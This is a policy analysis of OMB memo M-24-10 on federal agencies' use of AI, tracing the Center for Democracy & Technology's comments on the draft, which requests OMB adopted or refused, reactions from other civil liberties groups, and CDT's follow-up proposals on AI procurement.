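# The Center for Democracy & Technology's response to OMB memo M-24-10 on federal agencies' use of AI

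## What did M-24-10 require of federal agencies?

On March 28, 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which set binding rules on how US federal agencies use artificial intelligence. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put safeguards around any AI that affects people's rights or safety. If they missed that date without an extension or a waiver, they had to stop using the AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, welcomed the memo the day it came out. About a year later, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21.

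The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan organization founded in 1994, in the early days of the commercial internet. Its *2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists causes including federal privacy legislation, election security, and opposition to censorship and invasive government surveillance. According to *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Just Security's profile of CDT's chief executive, the organization's lawyers, policy experts and technologists make their case to policymakers and courts in the United States and Europe and work with technology companies on their policies and product designs.

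OMB carries out the president's policies on the internal running of the federal government, and it does much of this through memoranda that bind only federal agencies. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed M-24-10, whose full title is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memo applied to executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. President Biden's executive order on AI had not covered the independent regulatory agencies. A state that ran a benefits program with federal money did not have to follow the memo, and members of the public gained no new legal rights from it.

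*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the memo to two statutes and an executive order. Sorelle Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House, so this is partly an insider's account. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write guidance on federal use of AI, with public input, and to address bias and unintended consequences. OMB had not produced that guidance by 2022, when the Advancing American AI Act repeated the instruction and added that OMB should draw on the principles in an executive order from the end of the first Trump administration. In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for minimum practices wherever government AI affects rights or safety. Several of those practices had been recommendations in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House white paper, and the order made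 them part of the basis for a binding rule.

One commenter on the November 2023 draft doubted that OMB had the power to make an agency switch off its AI. In its published reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB based that power on the two statutes and its older authority over federal information technology, rather than on the executive order alone, which a later president could revoke.

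### Which uses of AI counted

Under the memo's broad definition of AI, no system was too simple to qualify. The definition included basic statistical models that learn from data but excluded software that only follows rules written by people. An agency's obligations depended on how it used the system. OMB gave the example of a program that summarizes text, which needs very different testing when used to summarize news articles than when used to review applications for veterans' benefits.

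The heaviest duties attached to two categories. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with "a legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on any of three things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment;
- access to critical government resources or services, such as healthcare or public housing.

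AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure (including voting systems), or strategic assets. For this category, the potential for harm was enough. But the words "principal basis" narrowed both categories. Friedler and Selbst point out that the *Blueprint* had covered any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people.

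Definitions like these leave room for argument, so Young attached two lists of uses that were presumed to affect safety or rights unless an agency showed otherwise. The safety list included controlling traffic systems and moving vehicles autonomously. The rights list included predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, screening tenants and detecting student cheating. Medical diagnosis was on both. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. An agency's Chief AI Officer, the official who coordinates its AI use and manages the risks, could remove a particular system from these categories, but only after a documented risk assessment of that system in its setting. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

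A use that appeared on neither list still counted if it met one of the definitions. Some commenters had wanted a closed list, but OMB refused, saying the government does too many things and AI changes too fast for any list to be complete.

### The minimum practices

To illustrate the practices, suppose a federal agency that pays a benefit wants a model to flag claims that look fraudulent. The model, trained on past investigations, scores each claim, and claims with high scores go to an investigator who can stop the payment. Detecting fraud against government services was on the rights list, so the agency would start from the presumption that every practice applied. Its Chief AI Officer might argue that the score only sorts files and is not a principal basis for any decision, but this example assumes the officer does not.

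Before using AI in either category, the agency had to complete a written AI impact assessment covering its purpose, risks and data. The agency would state the expected benefit, with numbers if possible, such as the amount of wrongful payments it hopes to prevent. It would record who stood to be most affected and how the model, or the people using it, could fail. It would also record where the training data came from and whether they suited the task. This matters a good deal here because if past investigators looked hardest at certain neighborhoods, the records will show more fraud there regardless of the true rate.

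Agencies next had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. An agency that could not inspect the model in a product it had bought could send the model queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Someone who had not been directly involved in building the system then had to review the assessment and the test results. For this "independent" evaluation, the reviewer had to be independent only of the developers, and could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer or another office within the agency.

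The memo said that agencies "must" assess and test AI, but only that they "should" not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. OMB was a little firmer when it told commenters that the memo directed agencies not to use AI in that case.

Other duties lasted as long as the AI was in use. The agency had to monitor the model for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety. Fraud changes as people learn what gets caught, so a model trained on old cases could become less accurate even if no one changed it. At least once a year, and after any significant modification, people had to review the risks and repeat the real-world test. If new risks appeared, the agency had to reduce them to an acceptable level or stop using the AI as soon as practicable.

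Operators needed training, including on automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. An investigator who opens a file already marked as high risk is clearly susceptible. The agency also had to determine for itself which decisions the AI could not make without additional human oversight. In the fraud case, it would probably require a person to decide whether to stop payments. The last practice common to both categories was public notice. The agency had to include a plain-language description of the system in its published inventory and give reasonable and timely notice to people who use the service and are likely to be affected by the AI. An exception for sensitive law enforcement information would presumably let the agency disclose that a model screens claims without disclosing what causes it to flag one.

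Agencies had further duties for rights-impacting AI, the first of which concerned discrimination. An agency had to record any use of data on legally protected characteristics, such as race or age, and test whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. It was also supposed to check for proxies, which are other data that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a ZIP code can for race. For the fraud model, a sensible test would compare how often it wrongly flags honest claimants in each group. The agency had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and keep monitoring for them after launch. If it could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions, to the extent the law allowed.

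Agencies also had to consult affected communities and, where appropriate, seek comment from the wider public, by means that could range from watching people use the system to holding hearings. For benefits fraud investigations, Young wrote that an agency need not consult the person it is investigating, but should consider when to ask civil society groups, academics or other experts about the technology's effects. Agencies had to weigh the feedback, but were meant to drop an AI system only if they concluded that it would do more harm than good.

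The remaining practices concerned individuals affected by AI-driven decisions. When AI led to an adverse decision about someone, such as a denied benefit or a finding that a transaction was fraudulent, the agency had to notify that person, provide a clear way to contact the agency and explain any right of appeal. It could delay the notice during an active investigation. If the person wanted to contest the outcome, the agency had to provide timely human consideration and, if appropriate, a remedy. Agencies could use an existing appeals process, and the duty applied only where "practicable", a qualification that recurs in this part of the memo.

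Finally, agencies had to give people a convenient way to opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative, where practicable. The White House put this right first among the examples in the fact sheet it released with the memo, saying that travelers at airports would "continue to have the ability to opt out" of facial recognition by the Transportation Security Administration without delay or losing their place in line. The claimant in the fraud case would not have this choice, because Young exempted AI that agencies use solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, evidently because fraudsters would opt out. In the fact sheet's fraud example, the White House promised human oversight of important decisions and a chance to seek a remedy, but did not mention opting out.

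### Deadlines, waivers and exclusions

The draft had set August 1, 2024 as the deadline for these requirements. Many commenters thought that was too soon, and OMB moved it to December 1. An agency that could not feasibly meet the requirements for a particular use could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year if it applied before October 15. It had to explain what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and OMB would not renew the extension.

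An agency could grant itself a waiver. After a risk assessment of a specific system in its context, the Chief AI Officer could exempt that system from one or more practices by finding in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is much more open to interpretation. A benefits agency could invoke it, for instance, if it thought that switching off its fraud model would let through many false claims, though the officer would still have to justify each waived practice in writing. The officer could also waive the duty to let people opt out if a human alternative would be less fair or if offering one would impose undue hardship on the agency.

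Some commenters objected that the waiver power gave one official too much discretion. OMB kept the power but added public disclosure. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it was still valid. The agency had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, to the extent law and government policy allowed.

The memo did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems, and Executive Order 14110 had reserved them for a separate presidential memorandum. Commenters feared that agencies would apply the label too broadly to exempt tools for policing or immigration. OMB replied that the executive order required the exclusion and that the statutory definition limits what agencies can put in the category. Intelligence agencies were also exempt from the minimum practices for their other systems.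 The Department of Defense had to follow those practices but did not have to list its AI uses individually.

M-24-10 required each agency to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days, who could be an existing official with significant AI expertise. The largest agencies also had to set up a governance board under their deputy secretary. Within 180 days, each agency had to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memo. One example is the Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). Agencies already had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, and from 2024 they also had to mark which ones affected rights or safety and describe how they were managing the risks.

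The memo set no penalty for agencies that failed to comply. Commenters had suggested that OMB make its approval of agency budgets depend on compliance, which it clearly has the power to do. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to that one in advance.

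## What had CDT asked for, and how much of it did the memo contain?

CDT sent OMB 24 pages of comments on the draft of M-24-10 on December 5, 2023, the last day OMB accepted them. CDT (2023) asked for changes to the draft and for further guidance to go with it. Of the 19 requests in the table below, OMB adopted two, adopted seven in part and refused ten.

CDT supported much of the draft. It called the minimum practices that OMB had taken from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* essential, including impact assessments, opt-outs and consultation with affected groups. It thought the lists of presumed uses were effective and asked OMB not to remove anything from them. Most of its requests were meant to help agencies apply the rules consistently and let outsiders check that they had.

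### CDT's requests

CDT wanted three additions to the list of uses presumed to affect rights. The first concerned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates civil and administrative violations as well as crimes. ICE uses license plate readers, face recognition and DNA testing in its civil work, and CDT thought neither the policing entry nor the immigration entry in the draft clearly covered this use. CDT cited a report that ICE had used face recognition on the driver's license photographs of one in three US adults.

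The second addition was surveillance in public housing. Local housing authorities had used federal safety grants to buy cameras, many with face recognition, and used them to catch and evict tenants who broke lease terms. CDT took this from a *Washington Post* investigation, and the federal housing department has since said that the grants did not cover such uses. The last addition was AI that targets union membership or workplace organizing. CDT pointed OMB to a fuller proposal on this by the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

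Even with a good list of risky uses, officials have to recognize those that are not on it. CDT cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists, asked to find the risks in an AI system, made poor judgments about who might be harmed and how. It also quoted NASA's inspector general, who found that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. CDT therefore asked OMB for public guidance with worked examples, a cross-agency working group, and a contact at OMB for agencies unsure how to classify a system.

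Under the draft, an agency that could not quantify the benefit of its AI had to explain why AI was "a good fit" for the task. CDT wanted every agency to compare the expected benefit with that of options that do not use AI, which is a harder test. For instance, a benefits agency might find that its fraud model works as intended but that a clearer application form would prevent more wrongful payments.

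CDT's main worry about discrimination was missing data. In the draft, OMB told agencies to test whether AI performed worse for some demographic groups, but an agency that does not know its applicants' race cannot do this directly. CDT cited a review in which 21 of 25 agencies described a lack of demographic data as a barrier to carrying out their equity plans. It also quoted testimony, from a Government Accountability Office report, that employees "prefer to remain unaware" of bias because they fear litigation. That is one person's account, but the incentive is plausible.

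CDT asked OMB to interpret two federal laws, the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Privacy Act, so that agencies could more easily gather and use demographic data for bias testing, with safeguards against other uses. It also wanted advice on when to estimate missing data. One established method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and where they live. CDT acknowledged that the method can overstate or understate a disparity, but thought it useful for showing which group fares worse. For sexual orientation or religion, it said there may be good reasons not to estimate at all. CDT said an agency with no data should still check the model's inputs by hand for obvious proxies for these traits.

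CDT also suggested that OMB consider requiring agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm". Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people, so one may burden a particular group less. CDT relied on a 2023 paper by Emily Black and colleagues, who concluded that such an alternative almost always exists. Developers already compare candidate models before choosing one, so CDT expected the search to take few extra resources.

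CDT feared that the waiver power would tempt agencies to skip the safeguards altogether. It proposed a strong presumption against waivers, and wanted agencies to issue a single waiver for a group of systems only in extraordinary circumstances. It offered as a model the case law on agencies that issue rules without first taking public comment. Courts have refused to excuse the lack of comment when an agency merely asserts an emergency, cites its own efficiency goals or says it had to meet a statutory deadline.

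Its other model was the Federal Communications Commission, which excuses a telecommunications carrier from a rule only if the carrier's petition meets three statutory tests. The comparison is imperfect because the commission judges someone else's petition, whereas an agency's own Chief AI Officer would grant its waivers, but that difference arguably justifies a stricter standard. CDT also wanted agencies to publish and explain each waiver, and OMB to report every year on whether agencies were granting them appropriately.

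CDT objected that the draft did not cover federal grants, and the housing cameras show why. CDT asked OMB to make Chief AI Officers responsible for the risks of AI that their agencies fund, and to give grantmakers guidance. The draft also exempted research and development from the minimum practices. In a smaller request, CDT asked that those practices apply whenever the research involved human subjects.

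CDT wrote at length about the AI use case inventories, which agencies already had to publish under an earlier executive order. Stanford researchers had reviewed 220 agencies and found that three in four of those potentially required to publish an inventory had not. Some of these may have had no AI to report, but the researchers also found that nearly half of the 49 agencies with publicly known uses of AI had published no inventory.

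The inventories that did exist were often uninformative. CDT reviewed them in the summer of 2023 and found descriptions ranging from one line to full paragraphs, usually without dates. One entry from the National Institutes of Health read, in full, "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats", which states the goal but not what the AI does. CDT asked OMB to require each entry to state the system's inputs, what it predicts or decides, and how the agency would measure success. It also wanted one central inventory, a public list of agencies that had failed to file, and a link from each rights-impacting or safety-impacting use to its AI impact assessment.

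Under the draft, agencies had to list their AI uses publicly only "to the extent practicable" and consistent with rules protecting sensitive law enforcement information. CDT also asked OMB to define both limits narrowly, and to create a classified annex so that congressional committees and other overseers could see the information withheld from the public.

Its remaining requests were about how agencies buy AI. It proposed a standard questionnaire for vendors, testing of products before purchase, and legal review of contracts for AI that affects rights or safety. For a forthcoming report, CDT had interviewed experts who work with the federal government, and all of them doubted that agencies were making meaningful plans to monitor AI after buying it.

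### Pressure from other commenters

Changes to the memo can rarely be traced to CDT, because many groups wanted the same things and OMB's reply to the 208 submissions it received attributed proposals only to "some commenters" or "one commenter". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023), for example, asked OMB to maintain or expand the list of rights-impacting uses, limit agencies' discretion over waivers and cover federally funded programs. Friedler and Chen (2023), writing for the research institute Data & Society, urged OMB to keep the presumptions and minimum practices in the final text. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wanted clearer exemptions from the public inventories and more oversight of them.

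In January 2024, CDT and eight of these groups combined their requests in a five-page summary. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* gives the group and page number behind each request, so readers can tell which ones CDT made. For example, the additions on immigration, public housing and union organizing came from CDT and the Center for American Progress, while the request for a central inventory cites only CDT's comments. Almost every group wanted tighter rules on waivers.

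Other groups made several of the more far-reaching requests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted OMB to ban some uses, such as emotion recognition. The ACLU, the Brennan Center and two others asked OMB to reconsider the exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems, and the Brennan Center also proposed an outside oversight body. OMB refused the bans, saying its rules already allowed AI only where agencies could manage the risks. Data & Society made a smaller request, that OMB delete "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult affected groups, and the final memo omits the phrase from that duty.

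OMB was also under pressure to require less of agencies. Stanford RegLab (2023), whose researchers had produced the inventory study that CDT cited, supported the draft overall but warned that it could subject harmless tools to needless bureaucracy. The signatories, several of whom had worked in government, wanted a narrower definition of rights-impacting AI. As an extreme example, they cited the Postal Service, which could not let people who send letters opt out of digit recognition, a technique pioneered in 1965 that it relies on.

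They also argued that agencies should be free to use an AI tool that is less biased than the existing process, noting that 44% of human decisions on food assistance contain errors. This does not really conflict with CDT's request for a comparison with non-AI options, since both would require an agency to measure how well it does without AI. Stanford RegLab, like CDT, asked OMB to make demographic data easier to access.

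### What OMB changed

The table compares CDT's requests with Young's final memo.

| CDT's request | Result | What the final memo contained |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every use on the draft lists | Partly adopted | Nearly all stayed, but responses to insider threats and virtual-reality workplace training came off |
| Add ICE's civil enforcement work | Partly adopted | A new entry for forecasting individuals' migration, but none for civil enforcement |
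| Add surveillance of public housing tenants | Adopted | A new entry for monitoring tenants in public housing |
| Add uses that target union organizing | Refused | No such entry, though workplace surveillance stayed on the list |
| Review the lists regularly, with public comment | Refused | No review process, but the lists moved to an appendix for easier updating |
| Create a cross-agency group and an OMB contact to help classify uses | Partly adopted | An interagency council to share templates and testing resources, but no designated contact |
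| Compare AI with non-AI options | Partly adopted | Agencies "should" show that AI is better suited than alternatives, but only if they cannot quantify its benefit |
| Advise on bias testing without demographic data | Refused | No advice on collecting or estimating the data |
| Consider requiring a search for less discriminatory algorithms | Refused | No such duty |
| Presume against waivers and restrict group waivers | Refused | The same two grounds as in the draft, with group waivers still available |
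| Publish waivers with reasons | Adopted | A public summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow |
| Report yearly on agencies' use of waivers | Refused | No such duty for OMB |
| Apply the practices to research on human subjects | Refused | No such rule, and most basic and applied research falls outside the memo |
| Cover federal grants | Refused | Only encouragement to consider the practices when setting grant criteria |
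| Mark rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in inventories, with reasons | Partly adopted | Agencies must mark them, but publish reasons only for taking a presumed use out of the category |
| Narrow the exceptions to public listing | Partly adopted | No "practicable" limit, and published totals for unlisted uses, but no guidance on sensitive law enforcement information |
| Set standards for inventory entries and require a central inventory | Refused | Neither, though OMB promised detailed instructions later |
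| Publish AI impact assessments | Refused | No duty to publish them |
| Guide agencies on buying AI | Partly adopted | Recommendations, including a new one on monitoring after purchase, but no binding rules |

The public housing entry is CDT's clearest success on the lists, but it would not have covered the cameras that prompted the request. The presumption applies to the activities and decisions of federal agencies, and local housing authorities bought the cameras with federal grants and used them. To cover them, OMB would also have had to accept the request on grants. OMB replied that federal financial assistance was out of scope because the two statutes and the executive order behind the memo deal with agencies' own use of AI. The ACLU pointed out the same gap when the final memo came out, saying the memo did not protect people from abuses by state agencies that receive federal money.

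The memo did little of what CDT had asked for on immigration. Young added an entry for identifying people by their faces or other biometrics in publicly accessible spaces, which would cover some of what ICE does. But in the final text she also put the words "in law enforcement contexts" in front of the whole list of policing tools, including license plate readers. An agency could argue that a civil immigration case is not a law enforcement context, and CDT had wanted OMB to remove that uncertainty.

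OMB said it had considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI in the proposed way, whether the use was specific enough for safeguards to work, and whether the draft already covered it. It did not explain why it rejected individual proposals, so its reason for leaving out union organizing is unknown. OMB saw no need for a formal review of the lists because the statutes already require it to update the memo periodically.

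Other changes made the lists narrower, as Stanford RegLab had wanted. The presumption in Young's draft applied to AI that would "meaningfully influence" an outcome, while the final memo required significant influence. The final memo also changed the entry on access to "government benefits or services" to "critical government resources or services". Each of these small changes gives an agency more room to argue that a system falls outside the rules.

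Commenters disagreed about demographic data. Some, including CDT, wanted it to be easier to collect, while others opposed an expanded duty to collect and store it because agencies might use it for other purposes. OMB said that reinterpreting the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Privacy Act was beyond the memo's scope, and that it had focused on what agencies could do with data they already had. That limit is defensible for a memo about AI, but agencies still had to test for disparities between demographic groups, and the memo did not make this easier for agencies that lacked the data. OMB did not mention less discriminatory algorithms in its reply.

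CDT had asked for only some of the improvements to the waiver rules. Under Young's draft, a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, and the officer had to reconsider it only if conditions changed significantly. The final memo added yearly certification, which addressed other commenters' proposals for periodic reviews and time limits. The publication requirement was closer to CDT's request, but the draft had already told agencies to report waivers in their inventories, so the final memo mainly added the public justification. OMB was relying on publicity to discourage weak waivers, while CDT had also wanted a stricter test for granting them.

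OMB rejected calls to publish more documents and tighten the inventory rules because existing laws and policies limit the release of some material, including law enforcement material and internal deliberations. That is a fair reason not to publish every impact assessment, but a weaker one for refusing CDT's requests for dated entries, plain language and a central website, which would reveal nothing sensitive. OMB could still include these in its later instructions.

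The inventory rule no longer contains the word "practicable," which agencies could have used as an excuse for leaving a system out. The word came from the Advancing American AI Act, however, so an agency could perhaps still rely on the statute. Agencies must now also publish totals for the systems they don't list, including how many affect rights or safety. This requirement is closer to a proposal by Data & Society than to the classified annex CDT had asked for.

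OMB put off binding rules on procurement because the Advancing American AI Act and the executive order both called for a separate action on contracts. It then asked the public what that action should contain, and CDT (2024) responded on April 29.

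## What did CDT praise, and what did it want agencies to do next?

Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president, welcomed M-24-10 in a statement on the day OMB released it. TechTarget, a technology news site, quoted one sentence of the statement and paraphrased the rest. Givens called the memo an important step for a federal government that leads by example. In the quoted sentence, she said CDT was "glad to see detailed guidance", since many agencies were trying to solve similar problems and would otherwise have had to manage AI's risks alone. She added that the memo supports transparency and consistent processes, and elaborates on agencies' ability to buy AI responsibly. A second news report, carried by Nordot, also describes CDT as praising the federal example, the consistent rules and the transparency.

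### The provisions behind the praise

M-24-10 did not bind companies or state governments, so it could influence them only by example or through what federal agencies buy. Its main example was the rule that an agency must apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Chloe Autio, an AI governance consultant, highlighted this rule in *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. She contrasted the memo's binding rules with the voluntary frameworks that large technology companies had accepted. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, also said the government was leading by example, but he thought Congress still had to act because the memo did not cover private industry.

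The memo's text best supports the point about shared guidance. It gave every agency the same definitions, lists and safeguards, so an agency considering face recognition did not have to work out for itself whether the technology was risky or what to test. The agency still had to apply the definitions to its own system, and CDT had asked in December 2023 for more help with this than OMB gave.

Givens could cite the yearly inventories, the notices to people affected by AI and the public summaries of waivers as examples of transparency. The common deadline and the requirement that every agency have a Chief AI Officer created the consistent processes. But each officer could waive required practices or take a system off the lists of uses presumed to affect rights or safety, so agencies could end up treating similar systems quite differently.

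Her point about procurement had the least support, because OMB had postponed binding rules on buying AI. At that stage, CDT was welcoming OMB's advice and its promise to do more.

### Reactions from other groups

Other civil liberties groups welcomed the memo on the same day but were more critical. The ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step". It approved of the broad range of uses that OMB presumed to affect rights and safety, and of the new transparency about waivers. It objected mainly that OMB had left national security systems and intelligence agencies largely outside the rules. These agencies use AI to help decide whom to watch, put on watchlists and target with lethal weapons, and the ACLU said they had no specific safeguards for these uses. It also feared that the exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information would undermine the memo.

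The Brennan Center (2024) thought the memo put "much-needed checks" on policing, immigration enforcement and public services, but that agencies could avoid them too easily. An agency could waive a required practice or decide that a system did not affect rights or safety, and no outside body would review either decision. Faiza Patel, who directs the center's liberty and national security program, wanted exemptions only in "truly exceptional circumstances" and wanted OMB to be able to challenge them.

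In a longer analysis, the Brennan Center doubted that agencies would police themselves well, citing the Department of Homeland Security, whose privacy and civil rights offices it described as chronically understaffed and cut off from operational decisions. The center did not think these flaws had to doom the memo, provided agencies limited their own use of its exceptions. Its analyst Amos Toh told Federal News Network that the grounds for waivers were "highly subjective" and that agencies should never be able to waive some of the practices.

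In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OMB to extend the rules beyond AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision. Even without a waiver, an agency could rely heavily on AI and still argue that it did not meet that test. EPIC also wanted stricter oversight of waivers and of military and national security AI. It still said the memo went further than most US regulation of AI, and it credited OMB with strengthening the duty to consult affected communities.

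Neither TechTarget nor Nordot reports that Givens raised any of these objections. News reports often leave out a statement's qualifications, so this is weak evidence about the full text, but the reporters evidently took CDT's reaction as favorable. Nordot contrasted CDT's applause with the "mixed reviews" from other groups. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, also praised the memo, according to the coalition's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024).

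Ridhi Shetty, a CDT policy counsel, told IAPP that the memo showed the government was taking human review and oversight seriously, and she praised its emphasis on public understanding. But she found it unclear what checks would apply when agencies sought waivers. She also said agencies should treat the policies as a minimum to build on, and hoped OMB would make future versions clearer.

IAPP's reporter described these as waivers "to not disclose" the use of AI. But waivers under M-24-10 concerned the minimum practices, so Shetty may have meant either those waivers or the separate exceptions to the public inventories. If she meant the waivers, her concern was similar to the Brennan Center's but milder, and it fits with CDT's request in December for a presumption against them. IAPP does not report any comment from her on national security or the "principal basis" test.

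### What CDT wanted from procurement

CDT set out what it wanted agencies to do next in 14 pages of comments on AI procurement, which it sent to OMB on April 29, 2024. Many of the recommendations came from its new report, *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*. Agencies often buy AI from vendors who know much more about it than the agencies do, so CDT focused on what an agency should find out before it signs a contract and what it should be able to check afterwards.

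CDT proposed that agencies send vendors an "AI Responsibility Questionnaire" while still researching the market. Agencies could adapt it to different kinds of purchases, and companies seeking government business would learn what questions to expect. CDT acknowledged that officials would need training to use the answers well.

CDT also wanted agency lawyers to review every contract involving AI. Contracting offices often require extra approval only above a certain price, such as $1 million, or when a single company is bidding. But a cheap model can still do a lot of harm, and a vendor's standard intellectual property terms can prevent an agency from testing or explaining the system it has bought. The request was broader than the one CDT made in December, which called for legal review only where AI affected rights or safety.

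CDT's most technical recommendations were about the evidence vendors should provide. A vendor that claims its model protects privacy should define privacy and explain how it measured that protection. The vendor of a text-generating model, for example, could give it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages from its training data and record how often it reproduces the rest. The vendor should also explain why results on a test dataset would hold up in the agency's setting, since they do not always do so.

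CDT asked for results broken down by race, gender, disability and similar factors. It drafted a contract clause requiring any vendor that had not audited its product for bias to do so within a fixed time and then correct any problems. Vendors without the demographic data would have to explain what else they had done to make the product work equally well for everyone.

Even results for separate groups can mislead if the test is poor. CDT therefore wanted vendors to hand over each test input, with the model's output and score. It gave the example of tests that look for stereotypes by comparing how likely a model is to complete a sentence in two different ways. Some of the sentences are about girls and boys being smart, which is relevant, but one is about whether a civil servant was a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart. An agency that could see each input would know to discount the irrelevant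 ones.

CDT suggested that vendors would ideally also provide an interface where officials could try their own inputs before buying. One reason was that agencies often hold data they cannot share with a vendor before signing a contract. Its examples, OpenAI's playground and an interface from the AI company Hugging Face, do not fully solve that problem, because officials who entered real case files would be sending them to an outside company. Officials could still test invented cases and check whether the vendor had picked flattering examples.

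CDT did not want agencies to rely on vendors' tests alone. A vendor can assess its training data, but only the agency knows which data the system will process and what officials will do with the output. Agencies can already test products before awarding a contract, but CDT said many fail to use this power to eliminate weak bidders. It also suggested hiring independent auditors under separate contracts and requiring vendors to report and fix errors after launch.

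CDT also wanted agencies to carry out an AI impact assessment during procurement, alongside the privacy assessment that federal law already requires. The AI assessment would be required whenever an automated system would "make or influence" a decision affecting the delivery of a service. That is a much lower threshold than "principal basis", so CDT was in effect asking for part of what EPIC wanted, but only for purchased systems that affect services. It also asked again that agencies publish the assessments, a request OMB had refused a month earlier.

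CDT also proposed changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. Under the regulation, agencies generally check quality on delivery, but an AI model can pass that check and become less accurate later. CDT also suggested adding AI to the scorecard that a House subcommittee uses to grade agencies on information technology, possibly by measuring the percentage of systems with an independent impact assessment. CDT credited the scorecard with pushing agencies to adopt cloud computing. A poor public grade would have given agencies a reason to comply with M-24-10, which set no penalties.

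For contracts that involve personal data, CDT adapted terms it had written for schools buying mental health software. Vendors could use the data only to provide the service, and would have to delete it on request, certify the deletion, and hold subcontractors to the same rules.

CDT also wanted more companies to compete for these contracts. It warned agencies against specifying a model's size or computing power when a smaller one would do the job, and against automatically choosing the lowest qualified bid. It said OMB should seek out start-ups that might not know about its request for comments, since leading AI developers would "have no trouble" getting heard. Widening competition conflicts somewhat with CDT's demands for evidence, because large companies can more easily afford audits, detailed test records and trial interfaces. CDT partly recognized this, saying that agencies should not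 compromise on reliability or safety to include more suppliers, and suggested they offer support such as training datasets.

OMB released its procurement memo, M-24-18, in early October 2024. The government had bought more than $100 billion of information technology products and services in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), so the memo's terms could affect vendors well beyond a single contract. The memo required agencies to create or update their purchasing policies to reflect their new responsibilities for AI (OMB, 2024). Friedland's *OMB Issues Guidance on Responsible AI Acquisition* (2024) lists the memo's three goals as managing AI's risks and performance, promoting a competitive market, and collaborating across government.

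Givens's earlier praise for responsible procurement was much better founded after M-24-18. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Guidance on Federal Government AI Procurement* (2024) explains that the memo included transparency terms for vendors and directed agencies to share information and promote competition. CDT had made detailed proposals on vendor transparency and competition, but so had others, and CDT had referred OMB to comments by EPIC, the Brennan Center and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

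### What agencies had done by January 2025

Givens commented again at the end of October 2024, on the first anniversary of Biden's executive order. According to MeriTalk (2024), a government technology news site, she said the administration had taken "significant steps" toward ensuring that neither industry nor the government harmed people's rights. She said the work built on bipartisan progress and must continue "regardless of who is next in the White House". The election was days away, and Donald Trump had said he wanted to cancel the order.

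In another part of the statement, quoted by Andrews in *The White House AI executive order*, Givens said the next task was to go beyond "foundational guidance" to "durable, effective AI governance" in both government and business. By then, CDT was also more critical about national security. It said the White House's new, separate memorandum on AI in that field did not require enough transparency or independent oversight. The ACLU had made a similar complaint in March, but CDT's was about the new memorandum.

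Agencies had by then completed much of the preparatory work. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues searched the public records of 266 agencies and interviewed some Chief AI Officers anonymously. The paper was published in January 2025, but its data end on October 20, 2024, six weeks before the deadline for the minimum practices. Its figures therefore measure whether agencies had appointed officials and written plans, not whether those agencies had made any AI system safer.

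Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30%) had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, but many of the others were parts of larger departments, and it was unclear whether each needed its own. Among the 35 largest agencies, 33 had named one. Of the 80 officers, 71 already held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Some interviewees defended this as practical when time and money were short, while officers at larger agencies saw benefits in a full-time role. Holding both posts also bears on the Brennan Center's worry about waivers, since an official responsible for an agency's technology may be reluctant to hold up its projects.

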